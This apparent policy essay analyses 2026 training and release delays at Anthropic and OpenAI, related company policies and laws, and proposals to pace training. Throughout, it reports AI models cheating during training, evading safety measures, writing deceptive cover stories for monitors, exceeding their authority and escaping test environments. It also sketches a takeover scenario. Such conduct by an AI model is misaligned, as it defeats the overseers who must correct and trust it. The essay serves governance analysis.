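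The third delay was to training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic now required a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models. The company moved the start of pretraining from November to January, mainly to gain time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident, or suspicion of one, had prompted the decision.

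Some reports confused these delays. Johnson's article presents the six weeks as a delay to a model's public release, whereas the Associated Press's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a delay to training, as Amodei did.

Each delay had its own cause. Anthropic can improve its misuse classifiers without changing how it pretrains models, so the need for better classifiers was no reason to postpone the next run. Better security for the weights matters even for a model that is never sold, because a thief can steal it from the company's own computers. On Amodei's account, Anthropic would have had the same reasons to delay pretraining if it had released all its finished models on time.

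The hold on releases may still have made the training delay easier to accept. A company with finished models waiting for better classifiers has new products to release over the next few months, so it can delay its next training run without immediately losing sales. Amodei doesn't give this as a reason, and it would matter only until Anthropic had released those models.

Six weeks is a significant delay for this industry. Amodei points out that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it in a six-week delay if its closest rival carried on at full speed.

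One reader of StanislavKrym's post suspected that the pause was partly for show, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a group of models and already planned to spend the following weeks on later stages of training. Another replied that staff would have a strong reason to expose a fake pause after such a public statement. Outsiders can't settle this without Anthropic's original schedule.

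Even a real delay doesn't leave the chips idle, because Anthropic has to pay for the capacity its suppliers deliver. Researchers can use the time for experiments, reinforcement learning on existing models or the safety work itself, and what they learn may also help the next pretraining run. Overall progress could therefore slow by less than six weeks.

Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, as Roger Dearnaley notes in a comment on the same post. This could eventually slow progress more than the delay does. On the earlier assumption about research output and staff numbers, moving a tenth of the researchers would leave about 94% of the output. Anthropic would then lose about three weeks of progress a year for as long as they stayed in their new jobs, and after two years the loss would match the six-week delay. The loss could be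 smaller because some alignment research also makes models more useful, and Anthropic's coding agents may be able to do part of the researchers' former work.

### Staff who doubt that new models can be released

The delays came amid deep disagreement inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models, and that the problem could significantly slow the AI boom.

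The sources gave two main reasons. First, more capable models get better at finding ways to cheat during reinforcement learning, including ways around safety measures. Second, the most advanced models show less of their reasoning, and some write a deceptive "cover story" for the people monitoring them. One researcher said that models smarter than people could trick them, and that many of the methods used so far would then stop working.

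Some employees think researchers can solve the control problem, while others doubt it and say companies should stop training new models entirely. A middle position is to keep future frontier models in-house and sell products built with them.

Using a model in-house while withholding it from customers fits the stated reasons for restraint badly. If the danger comes from customers who want to plan attacks, a company can reduce it by denying them access. But if the model might deceive its monitors or break out of a test, the company's own researchers face that danger first, and they may give the model more powerful tools than any customer would. Employees worried about this second danger have a better argument for stopping training than for stopping releases.

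An Anthropic spokesperson made a similar point to Axios, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. The spokesperson cited the pretraining delay and said that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow model releases. The spokesperson didn't address training, but OpenAI had by then paused training twice.

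Some employees don't expect such commitments to last. Researchers and other staff told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives no longer understood how severe the risks were. The sources are anonymous and a small fraction of the two companies' staff, so the report can't show how common any of these views is, but it is good evidence that people who work with the unreleased models take both options seriously.

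A lasting policy of keeping models in-house would test a company's willingness to scale much more than anything in 2026 did. In every case in the table, the developer still had other models to sell, and most of the delays lasted only weeks or a few months. Unreleased models are also already valuable in-house. For example, a research version of Claude that Anthropic hadn't released helped one of the company's mathematicians prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had stood for over 150 years.

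### What led a company to stop training?

The stated worry is a better guide to whether training stopped than the decision to withhold a model.

| Case | Main stated worry | Did it delay a release? | Did it delay training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | Attackers could use its cyber abilities | Yes | No |
| GPT-5.6 | The government's security concerns | Yes | No |
| New Claude models, autumn | Weak filters against misuse | Yes | No |
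| Hugging Face breach | Agents attacking real systems during tests | No clear sign | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | Cyber abilities, in testing as well as after release | Yes | Yes |
| September escape | Agents getting out of a test environment | No clear sign | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and exceeding its authority | Yes | No clear sign |
| Next Claude pretraining run | Theft of the weights, and misalignment | Not directly | Yes |

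When a company or the government mainly feared misuse by outsiders, release was delayed but training continued. When a company feared what a model might do during training or testing, or that somebody might steal it, training usually stopped for a while. GPT-6.1 Astra is a partial exception, because OpenAI withheld it for poor alignment but shows no sign of having paused training again for that reason. However, OpenAI's new requirement for safety evidence before each reinforcement learning run appeared on the day the news broke, so poor alignment in one model could well delay the next.

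The categories also overlap. A model that can break into well-defended systems is useful to criminals and harder to contain during testing, which is why Astra appears in both columns. As models get better at hacking, more of them will probably raise both concerns. Companies would then delay training and release together more often, though the delayed release still wouldn't cause the training delay.

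The evidence for this pattern depends on what companies chose to say. They had reasons to present their decisions well, especially Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November. A company might describe a commercial decision as a safety measure, or announce a pause that it needed anyway for technical reasons. OpenAI's pauses are more believable because they followed embarrassing failures that it had to admit at the same time.

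### Did the next model come later?

OpenAI released its next public model after GPT-6 Astra up to two months later than planned. The two training pauses, which totaled about six weeks, stopped some or all reinforcement learning, but there is no sign that they affected pretraining. Anthropic's next pretraining run will start at least six weeks late. This one-off delay would mean about 15% less compute on a given date if compute grows fourfold a year.

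Companies announced those training delays for other reasons. Withholding a model doesn't seem to have delayed any successor. Model 2 followed Mythos within six months, Astra followed GPT-5.6 within about ten weeks, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed the shelved GPT-6.1 within two months.

Capability kept rising in 2026, the year with the most restraint so far, and the loss of OpenAI's models fell much faster than before. Restraint may still have slowed progress, because AI was also speeding up research and could have hidden the slowdown. Suppose a company would have improved its models 1.9 times as fast as the year before, but restraint reduced that to 1.7 times. Outsiders would see only a large acceleration and might conclude that restraint had no effect.

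### Did the companies plan to spend less?

Anthropic's spending plans grew while it was holding models back. Its long-term compute commitments rose by roughly $100 billion between October and November 10, when Model 2 had already been in-house for months. This rules out a large fall in what the company expected to spend, though Anthropic might have ordered even more without any restrictions.

OpenAI's own statements also point to continued growth. On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", although it proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August had barely reduced total compute for the reinforcement learning that the company analysed.

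Amodei has similarly ruled out a general stop for now. In the November essay, he writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Until then, Anthropic plans to keep building, but more slowly.

It is too early to see the effect on chips. Anthropic books capacity so far ahead that any cut in its orders because of the Mythos delay in April 2026 would only reduce the capacity arriving between April and October 2027. Even then, outsiders might not notice that a training run was smaller than it would otherwise have been, because neither company publishes the size of its runs.

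Too much else happened in 2026 to isolate the effect of withheld releases. Within about six months, the two companies dealt with breaches by their own agents, government restrictions, a public call by their staff to slow development, and strong competition for customers. Anthropic also prepared its share sale. Any of these could have changed their training plans. No similar company released everything on time and avoided these other events, and the two companies watched each other closely, so their decisions aren't independent tests.

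Anthropic's next pretraining run is due to begin in January, but Amodei has said the company could postpone it again if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then.

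## Can restraint in release turn into restraint in training?

Companies decided most of the 2026 delays case by case. Written rules could make restraint more predictable, but if a rule applies only at release, a developer can still train a larger model and use it in-house. To slow scaling directly, a rule has to apply before or during training.

### When company policies apply

OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, applies mostly at release. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the 2025 version, if a model has "High" biological or chemical abilities, OpenAI must secure it against theft and, before release, add safeguards against misuse. For "High" cyber abilities, OpenAI probably also has to add safeguards against misalignment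 before using the model in-house on a large scale.

In 2025 OpenAI hadn't yet specified which safeguards it would need during development at the "Critical" level. In August 2026 it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached that level, and it then described strengthening its safeguards "across all stages of the training process". The Critical rule did apply to training, but OpenAI seems to have still been working out what the rule required when the first case arose.

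The 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its safety measures. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment with regular risk reports and a narrower commitment to delay development if it both led the field and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. The new policy lets Anthropic take its rivals' progress into account, whereas the old one would have required a pause regardless of what they did.

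The timing of a company's tests also matters. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development if dangerous abilities appear before the right safeguards exist, and includes training among the times when a model can be tested. A company that waits until just before release to test its model learns about a dangerous ability after it has paid for the training run.

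### When laws apply

Laws in Europe and the United States also focus on release, but they cover more in-house use than their critics sometimes suggest. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examined these laws as they stood in January 2026.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and protect the model against theft. These duties start when the developer places the model on the market, which includes building it into a system and putting that system into service, even for the developer's own use. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most in-house use in the EU. They think its exemption for scientific research wouldn't protect a company that used a model to speed up commercial AI development, though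 nobody has tested these boundaries yet.

The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, goes further into training. Signatories agree to manage serious risks throughout a model's life, and to continue developing a model only if they judge those risks acceptable. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a signatory that wants to keep scaling has a lot of freedom to do so.

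California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect at the start of 2027, are nearly identical on in-house use. Both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Before deploying a model, a developer must publish a report on its risks. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also explain how they assess catastrophic risks from in-house use. They must review those assessments before using a model "extensively" in-house, a term neither law defines, and send the state a confidential summary every quarter.

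| Rule | What triggers the main duties | In-house use | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | Release at "High"; development at "Critical" | Some safeguards at "High" | Safeguards at "Critical" |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) | Regular risk reports | Covered by the reports | Delay only under narrow conditions |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Placing a model on the market, which probably includes using it in a working system | Probably covered | The Code covers development, by the company's own criteria |
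| SB 53 | Release, or "extensive" in-house use | Risk assessments and quarterly summaries | No duty to stop |
| RAISE Act | As for SB 53 | As for SB 53 | Registration before developing a model in New York, but no duty to stop |

The thresholds in the state laws may also miss important models. Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 releases fell below 10²⁶ FLOP, so the laws' duties for individual frontier models wouldn't apply to them.

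A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let regulators act against a release but give them no way to enforce the rules on a model that its developer never released. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could use such a model for years without regulators finding out.

This paperwork costs little compared with a frontier training run, so the laws probably won't slow scaling by making it more expensive. They could have more effect by informing officials. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* proposes that companies report on their in-house models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. With regular reports like these, a government could see the gap between internal and public models growing and ask for limits on training before the next release.

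### The case against delaying release alone

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a company shouldn't delay a model's public release unless it also slows development and in-house use. The argument starts with a scenario for how AI might take over. A company uses its best model in-house to build a better one, then releases it. If the new model is able and willing to take over, it does. Otherwise the company uses it in-house to build the next one, and the cycle repeats.

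Once a company has let a misaligned model automate its AI research, a safety test before the final release probably comes too late, even though the catastrophe would happen after that release. The model doing the research shapes the goals of its successor, which might pretend to be safe, outmanoeuvre the people deciding whether to release it, or escape. Rivals would also put the company under pressure to release something so useful.

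The post also argues that delaying release has downsides. Research continues in-house while the public, other companies and most of the government see only older models, so they have less time to react to what is coming. Power becomes more concentrated in the few organisations with the best models. People outside those organisations also can't use the newest models for safety research or for working out what to do about AI. According to the post, a limited release like Project Glasswing leaves most of these problems in place.

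When research speeds up, a release delay of the same length leaves the public further behind a company's internal models. If Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, as METR estimated, the public's 15-week wait for a Mythos-class model was equivalent to more than half a year of progress at the old pace. A company that wanted to keep the gap between its internal and public models constant would have to shorten its delays as its research sped up.

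The point about awareness is less convincing for 2026. Many of the strongest calls for a slowdown came from employees who had seen unreleased models, and Anthropic's announcement that Mythos was too dangerous to release got plenty of attention. A company can warn people about a model without releasing it, particularly if it lets independent evaluators publish what they find. Still, outsiders tend to take a model's ability more seriously once they can try it themselves, as happened with ChatGPT.

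The author concedes that a delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, though its longer-term effect is less clear because defenders also lose time to prepare. The author also concedes that release speeds up rivals' research, since they can use the model to automate their own work or distil its outputs. The author calls this plausibly the biggest downside of public release but guesses that the benefits outweigh it. A developer could reduce the problem by blocking requests for help with frontier AI research, which Anthropic has started trying to do.

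For models close to automating AI research, the author would even reverse the usual order and have developers release a model to the public before using it to build the next one. A developer could earn money from the model immediately but would have to wait to use it for research. In the toy model's terms, the developer would keep the outside value and give up some of the in-house value, which is the opposite of release restraint.

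### Is a delayed release a first step?

The last concession matters most for scaling. The post's author finds it "very possible" that delaying release would be a good step towards delaying in-house use or development, and adds that people who support delays for this reason should admit it, at least to themselves.

Restraint in release could lead to restraint in training because both decisions depend on the same evidence. Once a company has a test for whether a model is too dangerous to sell, it can run the test earlier. Officials may also find it easier to accept limits on training a model once they accept that a finished one can be too dangerous to sell. SB 53 already calls for large developers to review the same risk assessments before releasing a model and before using it extensively in-house.

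Anthropic's own proposals moved from restraint in release towards restraint in training during 2026. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* favoured blocking or reversing unsafe releases. By November, he wanted companies to complete a risk assessment whenever they started training a new frontier model or using it in-house, and the government to be able to block the training or the use. But the June position may not have led to the November one. In between, agents had broken into real companies' systems during tests, and Amodei had become worried that AI was advancing drastically faster than before.

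Restraint could also spread between companies. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which almost always become more interested in the practice. A delay to training could spread the same way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but worries that candidates will name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. Mowshowitz thinks a bigger problem is that Anthropic also encourages others to race by staying at the front, although it could influence them from second place.

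Delays can also give false reassurance. A minister who hears that a company has held back its most dangerous model may reasonably conclude that the danger has passed for now, even though the company's staff are using that model to build a stronger one. The company can cite the delay as proof that it takes safety seriously, and pressure for limits on training may ease. Restraint in release would then replace restraint in training rather than lead to it.

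A company's promise to limit training later is reassuring only if the company can tell when to start, and Anthropic noticed one large acceleration in its own research only after it had happened. Companies can reduce this problem by stating in advance what finding would make them stop training and letting an outside body judge whether they have reached it. The public can check very little about a general promise to slow down if things get worse.

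Events in 2026 only modestly support the first-step argument. Companies usually kept training when they withheld a model over fears of misuse, and the clearest training pauses followed security failures. Shared tests could still plausibly turn restraint in release into restraint in training, as Astra showed, but only if they measure a danger that is also present during training. For example, a better filter against customers who want to build weapons would hardly help a company decide whether to start its next training run.

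### Could withheld progress arrive as a sudden jump?

If a developer trains several stronger models, withholds them all, and then releases the latest, the public gets months or years of progress in one day. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that such a jump could leave society less prepared than a series of smaller steps would. The developer has been scaling throughout, so training need not jump.

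Limits on training can produce a different kind of jump. Suppose that each year the compute available for the largest run quadruples and better methods triple what each unit of compute achieves. If a limit freezes the size and methods of training runs for a year while research and chip deliveries continue, the first run after the limit could use 12 times as much effective compute as the last run before it. Under the refitted scaling law, its reducible loss would be 36% lower. Normal scaling would have reached about the same point by then, but in smaller steps.

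Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call this stored-up potential an "overhang" and point out that almost every way of slowing AI creates one. If companies move chips away from research, they can later move them back. If they wait before using new models for research, they build up unused capability. Unused algorithms are a particular problem because another country or company could steal them and use them immediately.

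Larsen and colleagues argue that a slowdown that creates an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the extra time gained before it. A regulator could also raise the limit gradually, so that companies can't catch up all at once. A limit would be most dangerous if it ended suddenly, because one company broke it or a new government abolished it.

### Amodei's waiting period

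Amodei proposes limiting how companies use new models in-house. After training a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" than earlier ones, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified government agency could make the wait much longer. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human understanding or intervention.

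The company could still train its next model during the wait, with people and older models doing the research. It could also sell the new model if that model passed the tests for release, so a waiting period would hurt revenue far less than withholding the model. How much the wait slows research depends on how much better the new model is at research than the old one. In the earlier example, a new model made research 1.9 times as fast as it would be without AI, and its predecessor made it 1.7 times as fast. If the company used the older model for 60 days, it would lose only about six days of research. If the new model instead made research three times as fast as it would be without AI, the company would lose about 26 days.

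The losses add up if the rule applies to every new model. A company that finished a model every two months would always be doing its research with the previous one. Lifland reports forecasts that assume the wait starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
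| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians of very uncertain forecasts. They are also generous estimates of the proposal's effect, because it covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. A company could try to avoid the wait by releasing many small improvements internally, none of which counted as significant. Inspectors would also have to decide whether a model that wrote a faster data filter or found a bug in training code was enhancing a future model's capabilities. Giving evaluators employee-like access, as Amodei calls for, would help, because hardly anyone outside a company could otherwise see such work.

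Anthropic is trying a shorter version on its own, which it calls an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future AI more capable. The delay gives staff time to find problems before the model starts affecting its successors. Lifland sees some value in practising the technique, even though the time gained is small.

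Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks a 14-day wait per generation is hopelessly inadequate and wants the company to stop altogether. If Anthropic is six generations of Claude away from losing control, which Häggström considers optimistic, six such waits would delay that by 84 days. The calculation is crude. Anthropic would keep working during each wait, so the actual delay would be even shorter, though the waits could also reveal a problem that leads to a longer stop.

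Lifland welcomes the longer wait but wants it extended further, and prefers direct limits on the compute companies use for AI research. Lifland also thinks making superintelligence safe will require slowing down for many years, far longer than America's lead over China allows, so any domestic waiting period would eventually need an international agreement.

### Pachocki's limit on prediction error

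Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, would limit pretraining instead. Developers would agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and wouldn't train past it until they had made a specific advance in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Then they would set another limit.

Perplexity expresses the same prediction error as loss. A log-perplexity of 0.70 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, meaning the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate that log-perplexity has recently fallen by 0.156 a year. At that rate, a developer with a model at 0.76 would reach the range where OpenAI expects new transformative abilities, 0.68 to 0.70, in about five to six months, so a limit there would matter soon.

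A perplexity limit would constrain scaling more tightly than a compute limit in one respect. Better methods reduce the compute a developer needs to reach a given perplexity, so the largest useful pretraining run could shrink as methods improve. A compute limit would still let those methods produce better models. But under a perplexity limit, a developer with spare compute could train a smaller model for longer to reach the same perplexity. That model would need less compute to run, so the developer could run more copies of it for research.

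The limit also doesn't restrict later training. Lorica relays Anthropic's objection that laboratories would have a reason to push reinforcement learning harder, which has its own alignment problems, and could use the wait to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. Those models could then probably improve AI further without exceeding the limit.

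Companies' losses are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity, and so their loss, per token. For example, a model with a loss of 0.75 per token and 1.2 tokens per word has the same loss per word, 0.90, as one with 0.60 per token and 1.5 tokens per word. A common limit on loss per token would stop the second model first. OpenAI staff replied that they could easily adjust for this.

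A company could also cheat by deliberately raising its model's perplexity. In an example from Larsen and colleagues, a very capable model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would give zero probability to some of the text it had to predict. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss a subtler one. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that developers could easily raise perplexity with little harm to the abilities they care about.

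Even so, Larsen and colleagues support the proposal as a start. They admit that a weak standard could crowd out better ones but think the industry could more easily extend an existing standard than create a new one. Davidmanheim would rather halt all training until companies agree on rules. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, hopes the field will accept common limits. Ajeya Cotra of METR calls perplexity a natural measure for such limits. Nobody has yet committed to a particular number.

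### Does Anthropic refuse to slow down alone?

Anthropic's share filing in October gave little sign that the company would slow down unless its rivals did too. Mowshowitz read the filing as a claim that Anthropic would lose to those rivals if it didn't let its models build their successors. An investor who accepted that claim would expect Anthropic to keep scaling for as long as its rivals did.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported on November 30 that Anthropic had delayed its next pretraining run without waiting for other companies to do the same. The delay doesn't fit a refusal ever to slow down alone, if that refusal is taken literally.

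But the delay also fits a weaker reading, that Anthropic will slow down alone when it would lose only a little of its lead. Research continues during the six-week delay, and Lifland estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although this is probably slightly too low. Häggström observes that Anthropic won't adopt the 60-to-90-day wait without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will too. The longer wait has a larger estimated effect and would also do more to slow the research that Anthropic's plans depend on.

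Investors don't seem to have taken the announcement as a threat to growth. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before and rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the essay. Many things move a newly listed share, but investors would probably have sold if they had expected the company to stop scaling.
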